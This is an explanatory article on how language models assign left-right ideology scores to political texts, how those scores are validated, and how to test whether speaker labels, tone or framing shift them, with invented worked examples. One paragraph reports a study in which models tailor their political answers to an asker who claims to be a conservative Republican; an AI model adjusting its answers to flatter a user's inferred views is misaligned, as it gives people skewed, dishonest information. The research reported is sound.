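# How speaker identity, emotional wording and framing change the political ideology scores that language models give to text

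## How language models score the ideology of a text

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers, auditors and companies use these models to place political texts, such as tweets, speeches, party manifestos and news articles, on a scale from left to right or from liberal to conservative. The model reads the text and returns a number, called an ideology score. A person or model that assigns such a score is called a rater.

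Researchers who study elections and coalitions need to know where parties and politicians stand, and they were measuring this for decades before language models existed. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, country specialists rate the positions of European parties. Coders at the Manifesto Project sort each sentence of a party programme into a fixed set of categories. Statisticians estimate legislators' positions from their recorded votes, or documents' positions from word counts. Surveys and hand coding are expensive, and new results come out only every few years. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) puts the cost of rating 900 tweets at £1,626 with human raters and $1.50 with OpenAI's GPT-4.

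An ideology score is useful only if it responds to the right things. Suppose a Democratic and a Republican senator post the same sentence about border security. A rater who sees the party labels may score the two posts differently, even though they make the same claim. The rater may also score an exasperated version of a claim differently from a calm one. Whether these differences are errors depends on what the score should measure.

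### Asking and averaging

Le Mens and Gallego gave a model one tweet at a time, told it that the author was a member of the US Congress, and asked, "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" The model had to answer with a number from 0 ("Extremely left") to 100 ("Extremely right"), or with "NA" if the tweet had no political content. They did not define left or right in the prompt, and they told the model not to explain its answer. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0 so that the model would return its most likely answer. A second run should therefore give nearly the same number.

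For a longer document they split the text into sentences, collected a score for each, and took the mean of the numeric ones:

document score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Here k is the number of sentences that received a numeric score. If a ten-sentence leaflet gets six NAs and the scores 20, 30, 30 and 40, its score is the average of those four, 30. Le Mens and Gallego scored 18 British manifestos this way, once for economic and once for social policy. They also scored 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies, in ten languages, on a scale from anti-subsidy to pro-subsidy. For each US senator, they averaged over 100 tweets. The best models' scores were close to human ratings and to voting records.

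The NA option keeps text with no political content from counting as centrist. A rater who gave 50 to a tweet about a county fair would pull its author's average towards the middle. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) makes the same point about a panel of nine models that place parties in the Middle East and North Africa. In that panel's ratings, a zero puts a party at the midpoint of a dispute, while a blank means that the party is not in the dispute. Models differ widely in how readily they leave a blank. In Le Mens and Gallego's test of 899 tweets, GPT-4 Turbo gave a number to 469, GPT-4o to 557 and the small Llama 3 8B to 891. Two models can therefore average over quite different parts of the same document. A party label could also move a document's average by turning some NAs into numbers, even if every existing score stayed the same.

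*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) applied the same method to 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. Three models scored the manifestos sentence by sentence, from 0 to 5, on environmental protection and on climate change, and the final score was the mean across models. The models again differed in how many sentences they left blank. GPT-4o classed about 4% of the 23,932 sentences as on topic, compared with 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

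### Labels, comparisons and weighted scores

Some researchers ask for a category, such as "liberal" or "conservative", instead of a number. Categories are easy to check against human coding, but they don't show degree, so a text's ideology can shift considerably without changing its label. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) instead presents a classifier trained to place texts on a continuous scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

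Another option is pairwise comparison. The model sees two texts and picks the more conservative one, and after many such choices a statistical model converts the wins and losses into positions. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text i a hidden position zᵢ and sets the probability that text i beats text j at

P(i beats j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

Texts with equal positions each win half the time, and a text one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time. The rater doesn't have to interpret a score such as "65". However, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of texts unless the researcher samples the pairs.

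Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models asked for direct scores bunch their answers on a few numbers, a problem that comparisons avoid. When asked to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to give multiples of 5 and 10. One remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before answering. If it assigns 60% to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7, the temperature-0 answer is 6 and the weighted average is 6.4. In their tests, which covered fear of immigration, negativity and grandstanding but not ideology, weighted averages beat both direct scores and pairwise comparisons when the researchers used prompting alone.

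This matters when researchers are looking for small effects. Suppose a party label shifts those probabilities to 45% and 55%. The weighted score rises from 6.4 to 6.55, while the direct score rises a full point, from 6 to 7. If the shift stopped at 51% and 49%, the direct score would stay at 6.

### Ideology, stance, sentiment and tone

The sentence "I am sick of hearing that a small rise in the minimum wage will ruin this country" has an exasperated emotional tone (the feeling that the wording expresses). Its sentiment (how positive or negative the language is) is negative. Its stance (the position it takes for or against a stated target) favours a small rise in the minimum wage. Its ideology score on an American left-right scale should be a little left of centre, because the policy it defends is moderate. A calm version ("A small rise in the minimum wage will not ruin this country") changes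 the tone and softens the sentiment, but the stance and the correct score stay the same.

Researchers have often used sentiment as a stand-in for stance, which easily leads to errors. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but opposes Trump. Burnham defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and an answer need not express any feeling. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" could come from an enthusiast or from someone who has given up hope of anything better. AlDayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, compared sentiment and stance in 4,063 tweets that people had labelled for both. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had positive sentiment. The association between the two labels, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect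 match).

To turn a stance into an ideology score, someone has to decide which side of the scale it belongs on and how far out, which depends on the country and the period. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to rate a tweet calling for bold action on the climate crisis on a scale from -10 to +10. GPT-4 gave a range of -3 to -5. Its stated reasons were that government action on climate is typical of the left, and that the tweet named no specific measure and did not criticise capitalism. It declined to rate a tweet that only announced a run for re-election. Experiments that measure stance or sentiment therefore provide only indirect evidence about ideology scores, because a text can seem more negative without seeming further left or right.

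### The text's position and the author's position

The measurement target of an ideology score is what the score should capture, which may be the position stated in the text or the position of the person or party behind it. The two are easy to confuse because the questions sound so alike. To score single tweets, Le Mens and Gallego asked where "this text" stands, and they compared the scores with ratings from people who saw the text and nothing about its author. To score senators, they put 100 tweets by one senator into a single prompt, asked where "the author of these tweets" stands, and compared the scores with the senators' roll-call votes.

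If the target is the text, the speaker's identity is an incidental feature: it can change while the claim, and so the correct score, stays the same. If the target is the author, identity is evidence. A simple way to see this is to treat an estimate of the author's position as a weighted average:

author's position = w × (position of the text) + (1 − w) × (average position of the author's party)

As an invented example, suppose the border-security sentence scores 60, Republican senators average 75, Democratic senators average 25, and a single sentence gets a weight w of one half. The best guess of the author's position is then 67.5 for a Republican and 42.5 for a Democrat. A rater estimating the authors' positions therefore has good reason to score them 25 points apart, but one rating only the text should give 60 both times. With more text, w should rise towards 1 and the label should matter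 less.

A party label used in this way is a cue, a piece of information that can serve as a shortcut to a judgement. A speaker's name can also be a cue, because a language model can produce a score from the name alone, whatever text is attached to it. When O'Hagan and Schein gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators of one Congress, without any text by them, its scores closely followed the senators' voting records.

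Actual prompts often mix the two targets. Le Mens and Gallego told the model, but not the human raters, that each tweet came from a member of Congress. Corti and Siraj instructed their models not to infer positions from the party's name, yet a line above every batch of sentences gave the party's acronym and its group in the European Parliament. They plan to repeat the scoring without any information about the source. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of each score came from the sentences. When Gara's nine models rated Hezbollah on sectarian power-sharing, their scores lay 13 or 14 points apart on a scale from -10 to +10. The rating could reasonably apply to the organisation, which is sectarian in its social base, or to its platform, which contains anti-sectarian rhetoric, and Gara's explanation for the gap is that a model may score either one.

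A speaker's identity can matter even when the task is to score the text itself. Readers can't tell what political position "We will finish what we started" expresses until they know who "we" are. Burnham points out that among American conservatives "come and take it" signals support for gun ownership, which nobody could work out from the words alone. In such cases the speaker's identity helps determine what the sentence claims, so a fair comparison needs sentences whose meaning is clear without knowing the speaker. Topic framing, the choice of terms and assumptions a text uses to present an issue, raises a similar difficulty. Replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" keeps the policy the same but adds a judgement of it, and a rater may be right to take that judgement into account.

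### Rating a text and stating an opinion

Reports that language models lean left are usually about the answers models give when asked for their own views, not the scores they give to text. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions and compared their votes with those of political parties. The models clustered on the centre-left.

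Those answers also shift with who the asker claims to be. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, but the share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

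Rating somebody else's text is a third task, and the only one discussed here. A user can ask for the model's opinion with "Should the minimum wage rise?" The user can also state their own politics when asking, as in "As a conservative Republican, I want your view: should the minimum wage rise?" In the rating task, the user asks about a text and may identify its author, as in "A Republican senator wrote that the minimum wage should rise. Where does this text stand?" The model can answer this last prompt without giving an opinion on wages.

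Measuring a model's own political lean does not show how accurately it scores the ideology of texts. A left-wing political scientist can code a conservative manifesto accurately, and a model that leans left might do the same. Its lean could also bias its ratings, for example if it treated its own position as the centre and so placed every text too far to the right. But a lean that shifted every score by the same amount could not explain a gap between the scores for the same sentence under a Democratic name and under a Republican one, because it would shift both equally.

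## Agreement with human raters and voting records

Researchers usually test a language model's ideology scores by comparing them with a benchmark, such as ratings from people or positions estimated from votes. Most report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Shifting every score by the same amount does not change r, so a model that places every text ten points too far to the left can still have an r of 1.

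The parties in American politics are so far apart that a rater can get a high correlation just by telling Democrats from Republicans. Careful studies therefore also report the correlation within each party, which is high only if the rater can tell, for example, a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

### Tweets, votes, manifestos and speeches

For their test on single tweets, Le Mens and Gallego recruited 597 US residents online. Each person rated 30 tweets by members of Congress on a slider from "Extremely left" to "Extremely right", without knowing who had written them. About 20 people rated each tweet, and their average rating was the benchmark. All the tweets were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

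| Rater | Tweets scored (of 899) | r, all tweets | r, Democratic tweets | r, Republican tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained to guess the author's party | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| People (one half of the raters against the other) | 899 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o's figure of 0.92 excludes the 342 tweets it skipped as non-political. Many people had also marked those tweets "Not Applicable", so skipping them seems sensible, but it probably made GPT-4o's task easier than that of a rater who scored every tweet.

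Le Mens and Gallego trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on about a million congressional tweets to predict whether a Democrat or a Republican had written each one, and then used its predictions as left-right scores. These scores correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings, even though BERT wasn't trained on any left-right ratings. In another test, they asked the newer models how typical each tweet was of each party and subtracted one answer from the other. The results agreed with the human ratings about as well as the models' direct left-right scores did. A high overall correlation therefore can't show whether a model judged a tweet's position or guessed its author's party from the wording. Correlations within each party are better evidence that a model judged the position, and these were clearly higher for GPT-4 and GPT-4o than for BERT.

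People also disagree much more when the tweets they rate all come from one party. Ratings by two randomly chosen people correlated at 0.55 across both parties' tweets, but at about 0.2 within either party. GPT-4o's scores correlated with a single person's ratings at 0.70 overall and 0.34 within each party. One GPT-4o score therefore correlated with a person's rating as well as the average rating of about seven other people did overall, six for Democratic tweets and four for Republican ones.

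The prompt did not give the author's party, so these results are good evidence that models can score ideology from the wording of a tweet. They don't show how the same models would score a tweet if the prompt included the author's party.

The other three tests used longer texts or groups of texts:

- **Senators.** For 98 senators, the benchmark was a position estimated from roll-call votes by DW-NOMINATE, a method that places senators who vote alike close together.
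- **Manifestos.** For 18 British manifestos, the benchmark came from political scientists who had rated the sentences. The best models agreed with it about as closely as crowds of paid non-experts did.
- **Speeches.** For 36 European Parliament speeches, the benchmark was the average rating by people who had read them in six official translations.

The best models' correlations exceeded 0.90. Le Mens and Gallego also found strong agreement within parties and, for the speeches, within the groups that voted for and against the proposal. They still advised researchers to validate the method for each new use.

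### Later validations

The models in those tests date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old. Later studies cover more countries and newer models. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) scored 235 party manifestos in 21 languages on six issues. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. A manifesto's final score on an issue was the average of these scores, of which there were up to 18.

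Their benchmark was the average position that country specialists had given each party in expert surveys. Because specialists disagree, the researchers also split them at random into two halves to estimate how well two such surveys would agree.

| Issue | r, models and experts | r, experts and other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 |
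| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

On most issues the models agreed with the experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave similar results.

The poor result for decentralisation may count in the models' favour. Experts placed parties across the whole scale, but almost every manifesto supported decentralisation. The experts had been asked about the parties, and they probably knew things that the manifestos left out. A model that ignored the manifesto and relied on the party's reputation might have agreed more closely with the experts.

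Benoit and colleagues argue from this result that the models were not recalling party positions from their training data, since recall should have worked on all six issues. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model may have learned less about parties' views on minor issues. In *Can ChatGPT accurately identify the position of parties?*, Bol and Bono (2025) had ChatGPT answer an expert survey's questions about eight French parties. Its answers were close to the experts' on prominent issues such as immigration and European integration, but less accurate on fringe ones such as urban-rural interests.

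Benoit and colleagues also scored 23 coalition agreements, for which no expert benchmark exists. Theories of coalition bargaining predict that an agreement will fall between the positions of the parties that signed it. The models' scores matched that prediction 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores based on hand coding. However, a model that identified the parties and placed the agreement between their reputed positions would also pass this test.

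In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models available in late 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored 1,063 news articles from -3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, their scores were 0.26 points to the left of the benchmark labels. They classified 48% of centrist articles correctly, but only 19% of far-left and 2% of far-right ones. The far-left figure is based on only 78 ratings (three articles, each rated by 26 models), so it is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy between the two extremes.

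A bigger problem is that every article gets the label of its outlet, taken from Ground News, a service that combines other organisations' ratings of news outlets. If a far-right outlet publishes a neutral report on a storm, a score of 0 is correct for the text but counts as a large error. A model that recognised the outlet and scored its reputation would do better. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that the models' own answers to political questionnaires did not significantly predict their rating errors, although a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 26 models.

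### Scores from names alone

A model may be able to match a voting-record benchmark from reputation alone, without any text. When O'Hagan and Schein gave GPT-3.5 only senators' names, its scores for the 114th Congress (2015–17) correlated at 0.97 with positions estimated from roll-call votes. The correlations within the two parties were 0.83 and 0.72. O'Hagan and Schein averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of the list so that no senator's score depended on who came just before.

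They then had GPT-3.5 score 250 tweets by each senator and compared each senator's average with the score for the name. They tried three prompts: one had the model score every tweet, the second had it score only tweets it judged to be ideological, and the third was the same as the second but also asked the model to explain its reasoning. With the third prompt, the overall correlation was 0.94, but the correlation among Republicans was only 0.47. The other two prompts gave 0.29 and 0 among Republicans. The high overall correlation does not reflect how poorly the tweet scores distinguished one Republican from another.

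Results for European parties are similar. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 pairs of party names with their countries and asked which party was more right-wing in each European Parliament election year from 1979 to 2019. They repeated each comparison seven times, kept the most common answer, and used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into positions.

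GPT-3.5's scores for political parties had correlations of 0.44 to 0.84 with existing measures, depending on the year and the measure. The scores matched the judgements of experts and voters more closely than they matched positions derived from manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect how people perceive parties more than the content of the parties' policies. They suggest that experts and language models may share sources of information and biases.

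Expert surveys and voting records are a weak test of whether a model's score reflects the text. Both measure the position of a party or politician, which a model can often estimate from a name. When the goal is to score the text itself, high agreement with these benchmarks could mean that the model is relying on the name.

### How a party label can raise a correlation

In an invented example, three Democrats have benchmark positions of 20, 30 and 40, and three Republicans have positions of 60, 70 and 80. A rater scores one text by each politician in the blind condition, without information about the source. The rater then sees the party labels and moves each Democrat's score 10 points left and each Republican's score 10 points right.

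| | Democrats | Republicans | r, overall | r, within each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 20, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80 | | |
| Blind scores | 40, 30, 45 | 50, 65, 55 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Scores with the party shift | 30, 20, 35 | 60, 75, 65 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Party label only, text ignored | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.93 | undefined |

The correlation between benchmark positions x and scores y is

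r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the blind scores this gives 1,200 / √(2,800 × 737.5), or about 0.84. With the party shift it gives 2,400 / √(2,800 × 2,437.5), or about 0.92. The texts have not changed and the rater has not read them any better. The overall correlation rises because the shift pushes the two parties apart, and the benchmark positions are far apart too. A rater who ignored the texts completely and gave every Democrat 0 and every Republican 100 would do slightly better still, at 0.93.

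Subtracting 10 from every Democrat's score does not change the within-party correlations, because it also lowers the Democrats' average by 10 and leaves each score's distance from that average, y − ȳ, the same. This holds for a constant shift of any size. Such a shift can raise the overall correlation, so neither type of correlation can be used to detect it.

Measures of error don't solve the problem here. The shifts reduce the average distance between score and benchmark from 10.8 points to 7.5, so the shifted scores look more accurate. The average signed error stays at -2.5 because the two parties' shifts cancel out. The 0.26-point leftward lean in the news study is based on this same kind of measure.

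A small party shift raises the overall correlation when party helps to predict the benchmark even after the blind scores are taken into account. That is likely when the benchmark is a voting record and the text is a single tweet, which gives little evidence of how its author votes. If the blind scores already matched the benchmark perfectly, the shift would lower the correlation, but only slightly. For example, moving scores of 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80 to 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90 reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.99.

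To check their own method, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the manifesto summaries, had GPT-4o score the summaries again, and compared the new scores with the originals. The correlation was 0.99 overall and between 0.95 and 0.99 on each issue, and they concluded that party names had no meaningful influence.

The result rules out large, erratic changes in the scores. But as the example shows, a correlation of 0.99 is compatible with a constant shift of 10 points in each direction on a 100-point scale, which would be 0.6 points on Benoit and colleagues' seven-point scale. The comparison also covered 2,298 pairs of scores, but only 1,412 summaries had contained a name to remove. GPT-4o had therefore scored the same text twice in at least 886 pairs, which would raise the correlation. The models that wrote the summaries had read the original manifestos, including the party names,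 so masking the summaries would not have removed any influence the names had at that stage. Benoit and colleagues did not report the average change in each party's scores, which would have been more informative than the correlation.

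## How to test whether an incidental feature changes a score

The simplest test is to give a rater two versions of a claim that differ in one incidental feature (a counterfactual pair) and subtract one score from the other. If the score should capture only the position stated in the text, the correct difference is zero, so the test needs no expert survey or voting record as a benchmark. It also detects a feature that shifts every score by the same amount, which a correlation misses.

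### Designing the experiment

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, ran an experiment of this kind on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They made five versions of each statement, one without a party and four that each named a different party. Four models then labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. These labels record a stance, but the same design works for ideology scores, with a few additions:

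1. Choose claims, half from the left and half from the right. They should be moderate, because a claim that already scores 0 can't move further left, and any of the speakers should be able to make them.
2. Write the versions so that only one feature differs. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" becomes "We Greens stand for" the same thing.
3. Ask people with different politics whether the versions make the same claim, and drop the pairs that fail.
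4. Include a blind condition for every claim.
5. Include a harmless control edit, which changes the prompt about as much as the cue does but should not affect the score.
6. Run every version several times, each time in a fresh prompt.
7. Collect human ratings of the same versions. Someone who sees two versions of a claim will probably notice the difference, so each person should see only one, chosen at random. A model can rate them all, because it has no memory of earlier prompts.

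The human ratings help explain changes in the model's scores. If people also place the claim further left when they see a party label, the label may have changed what the claim means, or people may share the model's bias. If only the model's scores change, a change in meaning is less likely. Vallejo Vera and Driggers could make this comparison because an earlier experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people code the same statements with randomly assigned party labels.

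A blind condition fails if the text reveals who wrote it. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 social media posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. They then prompted a model to answer as various invented people and indicate whether it supported each post, once with no author and once under each leader's name. However, a post that speaks for the government can only come from the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. A keyword search found such wording, which made at least one of the names implausible, in 46% of the posts. The mismatch between such a post and its supposed author may affect a model's answers, as may the author's politics.

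A cue can also have no effect because the model doesn't recognise it, and then a result of zero doesn't measure how well the model resists cues. Yeste and colleagues checked for this before the experiment by asking the model about each leader 20 times, and it named the correct party every time.

### The cue effect

The cue effect is the average difference in score between versions with and without the cue. For n claims,

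cue effect = (1/n) × Σ [s(claim i, cue) − s(claim i, no cue)]

where s is the score. To see why the pairing matters, suppose that each score is the sum of the claim's own position, the effect of the cue and some random noise. The claim's position appears in both scores and cancels out in the subtraction.

The effect of a text's content doesn't cancel out when researchers compare different texts. If real posts by union organisers score further left than real posts by restaurant owners, that may be because the organisers write more left-wing posts. In the Spanish experiment, even without names, the model scored Sánchez's posts much more favourably than those of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX. That gap was larger than the effect of any name. Comparing each leader's posts under his own name would have mixed the effect of the name with the effect of the content.

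In this invented example, a model scores the claim "A small rise in the minimum wage will not ruin this country" on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The exasperated version begins "I am sick of hearing that".

| Speaker | Calm | Exasperated |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 30 | 25 |
| Union organiser | 24 | 21 |

The effect of naming the union organiser is 24 − 30 = -6, and the effect of the exasperated tone is 25 − 30 = -5. If the two effects simply added up, the version with both features would score 30 − 6 − 5 = 19. It actually scores 21, so there is an interaction of +2:

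interaction = 21 − 24 − 25 + 30 = +2

Together the two features move the score less than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because both suggest that the writer is on the left, so the second adds less than the first. The effect of tone is -5 in the blind condition but only -3 when the union organiser is the speaker. An experiment needs all four versions to detect this interaction.

Now suppose that the calm claim scores 36 when the speaker is a restaurant owner, an effect of +6. The average effect of naming a speaker is then (-6 + 6) / 2 = 0, although both speakers changed the score. Researchers should therefore report the effect of each cue separately. They can also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, which is 6 here. Random noise can inflate this average, because positive and negative changes don't cancel out when their signs are ignored.

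The same problem arises when one cue has opposite effects on different raters. Yeste and colleagues found almost identical average effects for Sánchez and the centre-right leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo, even though the invented people on the left and right reacted to the two names in opposite ways.

### Direction and extremity

An incidental feature can move all scores in the same direction, for example to the left, or it can make them more extreme, moving left-wing claims further left and right-wing claims further right. An angry tone might have the second effect if a rater takes anger as a sign of strong views.

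The invented example can also include a right-wing claim, "A higher minimum wage will cost low-paid workers their jobs", with a blind score of 70.

| | Left claim (blind score 30) | Right claim (blind score 70) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in direction | 24 | 64 | -6 |
| Shift in extremity | 24 | 76 | 0 |

The simple average misses the shift in extremity completely. The solution is to calculate the average change separately for left claims (L) and right claims (R), and then combine the two:

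direction = (L + R) / 2

extremity = (R − L) / 2

A cue that moves left claims by -8 and right claims by +2 has a direction of -3 and an extremity of 5. A negative extremity means the cue pulls scores towards the centre.

The claims should be balanced between left and right. With 80 left claims and 20 right claims, a feature that only makes each score 6 points more extreme gives a simple average shift of 0.8 × (-6) + 0.2 × 6 = -3.6, which looks like a bias to the left.

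Researchers should use human ratings rather than the model's blind scores to classify claims as left or right. Some claims get a low blind score partly by chance, and their scores will tend to rise on the next run whatever the cue is. Sorting claims by blind score would therefore make a cue with no effect appear to move scores towards the centre.

Every claim should also appear with every label. If left claims carry only Democratic labels and right claims only Republican ones, a model that moves scores towards the named party will seem to make all claims more extreme.

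*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) similarly measures direction and strength separately. Its experiment compares how models respond to news headlines before and after the models are told whether the headlines are true. One measure records whether the responses become more positive or more negative, and another records how far they are from neutral.

### Noise and control edits

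A model can give different scores to the same text on different runs. Researchers therefore need to know how large an average difference could arise by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, and an effect more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be chance alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. Applied to a cue effect, with n claims and K runs of each version, this gives

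standard error = √((V + 2σ²/K) / n)

V is the variance of the true effect across claims, and σ² is the variance of the score across runs. The factor of 2 is there because both versions' scores vary across runs.

Suppose, as another invented example, that V is 16 and σ² is 9. With 100 claims and one run of each version, the standard error is 0.58. Five runs of each version reduce it to 0.44, but more runs can't bring it below 0.40 because the effect still varies between claims. With 200 claims and one run of each version, the standard error is 0.41. Adding claims is a better use of money here, because 200 claims with one run need 400 model calls, while 100 claims with five runs need 1,000.

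Pairing makes a much larger difference. If the claims' own positions have a standard deviation of 20 points, scoring 100 claims with the cue and a different 100 without it gives a standard error of about 2.9, even with five runs. An effect of -5 or -6 would be clear with pairing but much less certain without it.

Counting five runs of one claim as five separate claims understates the standard error, which in this example would be about 0.26 instead of the correct 0.44. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related observations. They also help when several claims come from the same speech.

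Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove run-to-run noise. The OpenAI models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested still gave some different labels across ten runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise because doing so can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions. At temperature 0, every probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. Miller recommends using the probabilities themselves where possible, and otherwise averaging repeated answers at the normal temperature.

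Paraphrasing a prompt shows how the model reacts to small changes in wording, which repeating an identical prompt does not. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

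In another test by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than repeated runs of the same prompt, but only two of those 14 were still significant when compared with a paraphrase. For one question about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text replaced by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A control edit should therefore be about as long as the edit that adds the cue.

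A speaker with no known politics, such as "a local resident", is a good control for a speaker label. If the minimum-wage claim scored 29 with that label, one of the union organiser's six points would come from naming any speaker, and five from naming a union organiser. The Spanish experiment has no such control in its rating step. The model supported posts less under all three leaders' names than with no name, and an unknown name might have had some of the same effect. This does not affect comparisons between the leaders.

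Counting changed answers is crude because it ignores the direction of changes and misses small ones. Yang and colleagues also asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject a woman clearly lowered the odds of "professor", but it changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Ideology scores show the direction and size of each change, so researchers can compare the average change for the cue with the average change for the control.

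### The ordered logistic model for three-category labels

Labels can't be subtracted directly the way numeric scores can. One option is to code negative, neutral and positive as -1, 0 and 1 and average them, as Yeste and colleagues did with reject, neutral and support. This assumes that the step from negative to neutral is as large as the step from neutral to positive. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, warn that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can distort the size of an effect and even reverse a difference between groups.

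Vallejo Vera and Driggers used an ordered logistic model instead. It assumes that the rater places each text on a hidden continuous scale and that two cut points, κ₁ and κ₂, divide the scale into three labels. The hidden position is the sum of an effect for the claim, an effect for the cue and random noise. As Williams and Quiroz (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models*, explain, if z is the hidden position without the noise, the probabilities are

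P(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − κ₁))

P(neutral) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − κ₂)) − 1 / (1 + exp(z − κ₁))

P(positive) = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(z − κ₂))

In an invented example, the cut points are -1 and 1, and a cue lowers z by 0.5. For an unclear claim with z = 0, the probability of a negative label rises from 27% to 38%. For a clearly negative claim with z = -3, it rises only from 88% to 92%. The shift on the hidden scale is the same, but it changes more labels when the claim is close to a cut point. In both cases, the cue multiplies the odds of a higher label by exp(-0.5), or about 0.61.

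Like pairing the ideology scores, including an effect for each claim in the statistical model keeps differences between claims out of the cue effect. With only one effect per cue, the model can represent a shift of all scores in the same direction, but not a shift toward or away from the center. Detecting both requires estimating separate cue effects for left and right claims.

The estimated effect, called the coefficient, is also hard to interpret on its own. The statistical model fixes the spread of the noise, so a coefficient measures the shift relative to the noise. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added claim effects, the coefficient for the far-right Freedom Party changed from -0.72 to -2.93, although the labels were the same. Likewise, an inconsistent rater can get a smaller coefficient than a consistent one for the same underlying shift. Predicted probabilities, such as the percentages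 above, are safer for comparing people with language models.

### Why tone and topic framing are harder to vary

A speaker label can be added without changing a word of the text, but a change of tone has to alter the wording and can easily alter the claim too. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied whether emotional wording influences models that judge answers, using edits meant to keep the original meaning but be large enough to notice. Their example of a frustrated tone takes a one-line arithmetic answer and adds that it "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality", which leaves the arithmetic the same but says something the original didn't. If an exasperated version of the minimum-wage claim also complained about greedy employers, a rater would be right to place it further left.

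Researchers often ask a language model to write the new versions of a text, but the model also makes other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which are programs that score the quality of a text. One film review full of typing errors scored -7.6. They had GPT-4o rewrite it so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the new version scored -5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the errors, so the two-point rise can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

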